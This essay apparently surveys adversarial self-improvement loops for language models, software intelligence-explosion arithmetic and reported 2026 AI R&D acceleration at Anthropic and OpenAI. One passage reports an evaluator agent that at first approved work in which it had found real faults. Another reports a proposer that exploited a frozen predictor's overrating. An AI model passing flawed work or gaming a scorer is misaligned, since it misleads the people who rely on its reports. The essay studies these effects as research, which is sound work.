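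Suppose a base model has a 30% chance of solving each of ten problems. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Accuracy on one attempt rises from 30% to 54%, but with 128 attempts the base model would almost certainly solve all ten, and the trained model only six.

INFUSER did better in mathematics, where it stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 128 on four sets of competition-style problems. This is the best evidence among these systems that training added some ability. However, the base model might catch up with more attempts, and the textbooks and 800 questions supplied outside information. On BBEH, a general reasoning test, the base model overtook INFUSER at only four attempts, so the gain there came mostly from better use of existing ability.

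Between rounds 2 and 4, R-Zero's success rate over eight attempts rose by 1.6 points, and its accuracy on one attempt rose by about the same amount. Both then fell, so the later rounds reduced the model's ability instead of making it more reliable.

Some of the gain can come from learning to format answers correctly. The Self-Questioning team trained one version of its solver only to present answers in the required format. That raised algebra accuracy from 44.0% to 55.3%, more than two thirds of the gain with voting. On multiplication, format training accounted for less than a quarter of the gain.

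### What would settle the dispute

The results so far favour the view that these models need outside checks to keep improving over the view that their improvement is open-ended. Performance declines early in loops that rely on votes, and adding outside documents or questions usually helps.

However, a reliable check is not enough by itself. Absolute Zero uses Python to mark its answers, but its scores also levelled off and fell in the test by Wang and colleagues. They measured it on mathematics while it trained on programming puzzles, so it may have kept improving at its own puzzles. More likely, though, a loop needs a steady supply of useful new tasks as well as correct marks.

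J-Zero is the strongest evidence for the open-ended view because it improved for ten rounds with no new outside information. Its initial judge was an outside check, but a fixed judge could not sustain the gains.

A decisive experiment would run five loops from the same starting models for at least 100 rounds of J-Zero's length, or 1,500 solver steps. One loop would use majority votes, one a frozen judge, one a judge trained as in J-Zero, and one a more reliable check, such as a proof checker or hidden program tests. The fifth would combine that reliable check with fresh documents. Each loop would need several runs and a version with a frozen challenger to measure what competition adds. The starting models should include one that already follows instructions and reasons well, so that basic training can't account for the gains.

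The final tests should consist of new programming and proof problems that play no part in training or in choosing which version of a model to report. Yang and colleagues recommend separately evaluating the model's ability, the accuracy of its feedback and the quality of its tasks, which would help identify the cause of any decline. To detect new ability, the researchers could set aside problems that the starting model fails to solve in 3,000 attempts. A model with even a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would solve it at least once in 3,000 attempts about 95% of the time.

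The open-ended view would gain strong support if the loop with J-Zero's judge solved more and more of those problems throughout the run. If only the loops with a proof checker or hidden tests kept improving, the outside-check view would be right. If every loop levelled off early, including the one with fresh documents, the researchers should repeat the experiment with a larger model, because a network of fixed size may have no room left to improve.

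## Whether adversarial training could make self-improvement rapid

A loop could keep improving a model for 100 rounds and still be slow. Self-improvement becomes rapid only if each gain makes the next one larger or quicker, and most of the loops described so far have no mechanism for that. They improve a model's skill at mathematics or conversation, while people decide how it trains. Only a loop that improves a model's skill at making better models is recursive. AI sped up AI research in 2026, mainly by writing code and running experiments for human researchers. There is little evidence that competition between models contributed.

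### When gains accelerate

Suppose the first round of a loop adds 10 points to a model's score, on a scale with no maximum. If every later round adds half as much as the one before, the total is

10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 10 / (1 − ½) = 20

and the model never passes 20 points, however long it trains. If every round adds 10% more than the one before, there is no limit and growth accelerates.

| Gain in each later round | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 | After 20 |
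|---|---|---|---|
| Half the previous gain | 19.4 | Just under 20 | Just under 20 |
| The same | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 10% more than the previous gain | 61 | 159 | 573 |

After five rounds, accelerating gains are only 11 points ahead of steady ones, so a short run is poor evidence of acceleration. Most challenger–solver loops have done worse than the first row, because their scores fell after a few rounds.

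The speed of progress also depends on how long each round takes. If every round adds 10 points, the first takes a month, and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before, then any number of rounds fits into ten months. Real rounds can't keep getting shorter forever, but progress could become very fast before they reach their minimum length.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, applies similar reasoning to AI research. Eth and Davidson imagine AI systems that can do all the work of AI researchers on a fixed stock of computer chips. In their simplest example, each system writes one paper a month. The first two papers take one system two months and make the software efficient enough to run two systems on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems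 need three months and progress slows down. If it takes three papers, they need 1.5 months and progress speeds up. If it takes four papers, twice as many as before, they need two months again and the pace stays the same.

More generally, the returns to research, *r*, are the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far. One doubling of software then multiplies the total effort by 2^(1/r), and the effort needed for each successive doubling grows by the same factor. But each doubling also doubles the research workforce, so

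time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/r) / 2

Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month, the next three take 19, 12 and 8 days with *r* = 3, or 41, 55 and 74 days with *r* = 0.7. Even with *r* = 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year, so progress can be fast for a while without accelerating.

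The main argument for diminishing returns is that researchers find the easiest improvements first. Eth and Davidson accept this, and *r* already allows for it. The outcome depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. The central estimates of *r* from past human research are 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for chess programs. After allowing for kinds of progress that such estimates leave out, Eth and Davidson guess that *r* is between 1 and 4 for AI software, with high uncertainty.

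Those estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, *r* could be lower. Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. That helps only as long as experiments on small models remain a good guide to large ones.

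An ordinary GAN lacks this feedback. A generator that produces better faces doesn't contribute to research on improving GANs, so its progress can't accelerate, whatever the value of *r*. A language model that improves by training against an opponent might later write better training code, but only if someone uses it for that purpose.

### What would slow an adversarial loop

An adversarial loop needs a lot of computation because a language model has to generate new answers, usually several for each question, instead of learning from existing text. Finding useful opponents can also take a lot of computation, as it did in the arms race between Go programs.

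The two sides also have to stay evenly matched, as in an image GAN. Acceleration would probably make this harder, since a bigger jump by one side leaves the other further behind.

The third bottleneck is the outside check. Checks are usually quick in mathematics, programming and games, but testing an idea about how to train language models means training one. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate the cost of using reinforcement learning to teach a model to propose good changes. (They are not the team behind adversarial flow models.) Testing each proposal by training a small model of 486 million parameters takes about 45 hours on one Nvidia B200 chip. The teaching might take 100 updates, with 8 proposals for each of 32 situations per update. That makes 25,600 proposals and about 1.15 million chip-hours, costing more than $16 million.

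Suppose a model needs an hour to write a proposal and testing it takes 45 hours. Making the model 100 times faster would shorten each round from 46 hours to just over 45, a reduction of about 2%. Competition might lead to better proposals, but it can't make the tests run faster.

### How AI sped up AI research in 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is that the pace has doubled, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure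 could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that share applies to the extra 0.9 in the index, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's help. METR reached its conclusion partly by ruling out other causes. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it lasted.

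Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) objected that the report "is missing too much". METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. The doubling is a reasonable best estimate, but the share due to AI is much less certain.

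Researchers at Anthropic used AI mainly as an assistant. OpenAI's figures better show what such assistants can do alone. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that people still chose the research goals and validated the results.

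Benchmarks suggest faster progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models are quickly getting better at the abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. METR's charts track how long a person would need to do the tasks that models can complete. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much slower growth on real work, which is messier than a benchmark. Both can be true, because benchmark tasks have clear goals and can be checked quickly.

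Even a real doubling of the pace doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating, because a useful assistant could give research a one-time boost. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) separates the feedback loop into three stages. Better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, and the third somewhat stronger.

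Davidson changed his mind least about the second stage, where a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back even a huge AI workforce. A doubling rules out the strictest versions of this limit, but the limit could still take effect later. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Infobae notes that METR had little confidence in this finding. Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he thought, but he is only moderately more confident than before that an intelligence explosion would follow.

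### Where competition comes in

An assistant that writes code for a researcher doesn't need an opponent. Adversarial training may have helped produce such assistants, but outsiders can't tell because of the redactions. Published systems that improve software or AI models are more informative, and they use competition in quite different ways.

In a March 2026 engineering post, Prithvi Rajasekaran at Anthropic described a design inspired by GANs. One Claude agent, the generator, builds a web page. Another, the evaluator, opens the page in a browser, scores it on four criteria, including originality and ease of use, and writes a critique. The generator then revises the page or starts again, and the cycle runs 5 to 15 times. The evaluator's scores rose and then levelled off, and Rajasekaran sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one.

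The resemblance to a GAN is loose, because the design improves a product without changing either agent's parameters. At first the evaluator approved work in which it had found real faults. It became strict because Rajasekaran repeatedly read its logs and rewrote its instructions, not because it competed with the other agent. Building a video-game editor with a similar design cost more than 20 times as much as using a single agent, but only the more expensive run produced a working game. The design's benefit on any given task also shrinks as the underlying model gets better. A newer Claude model could do many tasks reliably without the evaluator, which remained useful only on harder ones.

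Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, come closer to recursion. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would help. Practical versions replace the proof with tests. The Red Queen is a biologist's name for the idea that a species must keep evolving because its competitors do. The system works as follows:

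1. An AI agent edits the code of earlier versions of the system. Each version contains agents that do tasks, evaluators that mark them, and the editing agent itself.
2. For a fixed period, one frozen evaluator marks all the task agents, while the search also produces new evaluators.
3. At the end of the period, a new evaluator takes over only if it does better than the old one on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that people accepted or rejected.
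4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, and the search continues.

In some experiments, new evaluators also get credit for rejecting work that the previous evaluator accepted, much as a discriminator learns to reject the generator's latest fakes. The known answers in step 3 are an outside check that limits how far agents and evaluators can adapt to each other's mistakes.

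On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the best agent from the Red Queen search passed 82.1% of hidden tasks. The best from a search with fixed evaluation passed 75.0%. GPT-6 Astra, the model both agents use, passed 68.8% on the same low-effort setting without the evolved code. The two searches did about equally well for the same amount of computation, but only the Red Queen search kept finding better agents afterwards. It also used an AI code reviewer that the other search lacked, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having a reviewer from the benefit of replacing it with better ones.

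The results were weaker on tasks that no test could score directly. For scientific papers, a panel of four AI reviewers and no humans accepted 38.8% of the system's papers, compared with 21.8% of those from the fixed search at a similar cost. One of the four reviewers came from the system itself; without it, the rates were about 42% and 26%. For mathematical proofs, the best agent scored 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a method designed by people, but that lead disappeared without the system's own grader on the panel.

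The editing agent can improve its own code, so the design is recursive in a limited sense. But the underlying language model never changes, and better final scores don't show that each improvement took less effort than the one before.

### Learning which experiments to run

Lin, Wang and colleagues propose LM2LM, a method that trains a language model, called the proposer, to suggest improvements to how another model trains. Recursive self-improvement requires this skill. Instead of testing every suggestion, the system uses a second, frozen language model to predict how much each one will help, based on the results of earlier experiments. Reinforcement learning makes the proposer more likely to suggest changes with high predicted gains. From time to time, the system tests some of the proposals with the highest predictions and adds the results to the predictor's examples.

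The real runs are essential because, with a fixed set of examples, the predictor eventually ranked proposals worse than chance. Training had favoured the proposals that the predictor overrated. Ye and colleagues' frozen discriminator failed in a similar way. In both cases the remedy was to keep updating the scoring model, but LM2LM updates it with measured results instead of a contest.

The team tested proposals with real training runs on held-out tasks. The table gives the results for ordinary language models, which write one word at a time. Gains are reductions in prediction error, measured in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

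| Proposer | Average gain | Proposals with a negative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.9 | 70% |
| The same model, with 300 past experiments in its prompt | 4.0 | 41% |
| GPT-6-sol | 6.5 | 53% |
| GPT-6-sol, with the same 300 experiments | 6.2 | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained with LM2LM | 17.1 | 39% |

Lin and colleagues' model started out making harmful suggestions but learned to make much better ones than GPT-6-sol, a leading model from OpenAI. Its advantage comes mostly from larger successes, since it did better in only 52% of direct comparisons with GPT-6-sol's 300 experiments.

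LM2LM still doesn't complete a recursive loop, because the proposer's suggestions improve other models and not the proposer. It isn't adversarial either, since the predictor gains nothing when the proposer fails. *Evo²* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trains a model to make better improvements, in this case to the code around a programming agent. One role edits the code and the other diagnoses what went wrong, and both earn reward when the agent's score on outside tests rises. On the programming benchmark Polyglot, the method reached 82.1%, versus 62.6% for the best earlier method tested. Cooperative training can evidently produce a better improver, so adversarial training is at most one way to produce one.

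### How to test for acceleration caused by competition

The three views also differ on whether gains speed up later gains. In AI research as a whole, they probably did in 2026. This fits the outside-check view best, because researchers train models and measure the results before adopting a change. The open-ended view is right that gains can build on one another, but its explanation, competition, has no direct support here. The data-bound view is right about GANs, whose training signal fades as the generator approaches its data, but it doesn't apply to research that judges changes by experiment.

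Researchers could test the open-ended explanation by measuring how much computation it takes to achieve each of a series of equal improvements, with and without a learning opponent. A suitable unit of improvement is a halving of the computation needed to train a model to a fixed score on hidden tests. The total for each halving should include the computation used to train both sides, generate all their samples and run every experiment, including those that failed. If the stock of chips is fixed and each halving takes less computation than the last, progress is accelerating.

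The loop would need a proposer, as in LM2LM, and an opponent that earns reward for finding tasks on which the newly trained models fail. After each halving, the researchers would retrain the proposer with the improvements it had found. They would also run versions that keep the original proposer, to measure how quickly the easy improvements run out, and versions with a frozen opponent. These invented results would show that competition had caused some of the acceleration:

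| Proposer | Opponent | Relative cost of the first, second and third halving |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained after each halving | Keeps learning | 1.00, 0.80, 0.64 |
| Retrained after each halving | Frozen | 1.00, 0.95, 0.90 |
| Original | Keeps learning | 1.00, 1.30, 1.69 |
| Original | Frozen | 1.00, 1.40, 1.96 |

Successive improvements take more resources with the original proposer, whether or not the opponent learns. When the proposer is retrained, the resources needed fall by 20% with each halving if the opponent learns, but by only 5% if it is frozen. If the two retrained versions needed the same resources, the acceleration would come from better proposals alone.

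Retraining a capable proposer several times would cost far more than LM2LM's small test runs, so the companies that build leading models are most likely to be able to do it. METR spent weeks at Anthropic, which is a precedent for letting outsiders examine the results, but the measurement would be little use to others if the company redacted the costs.
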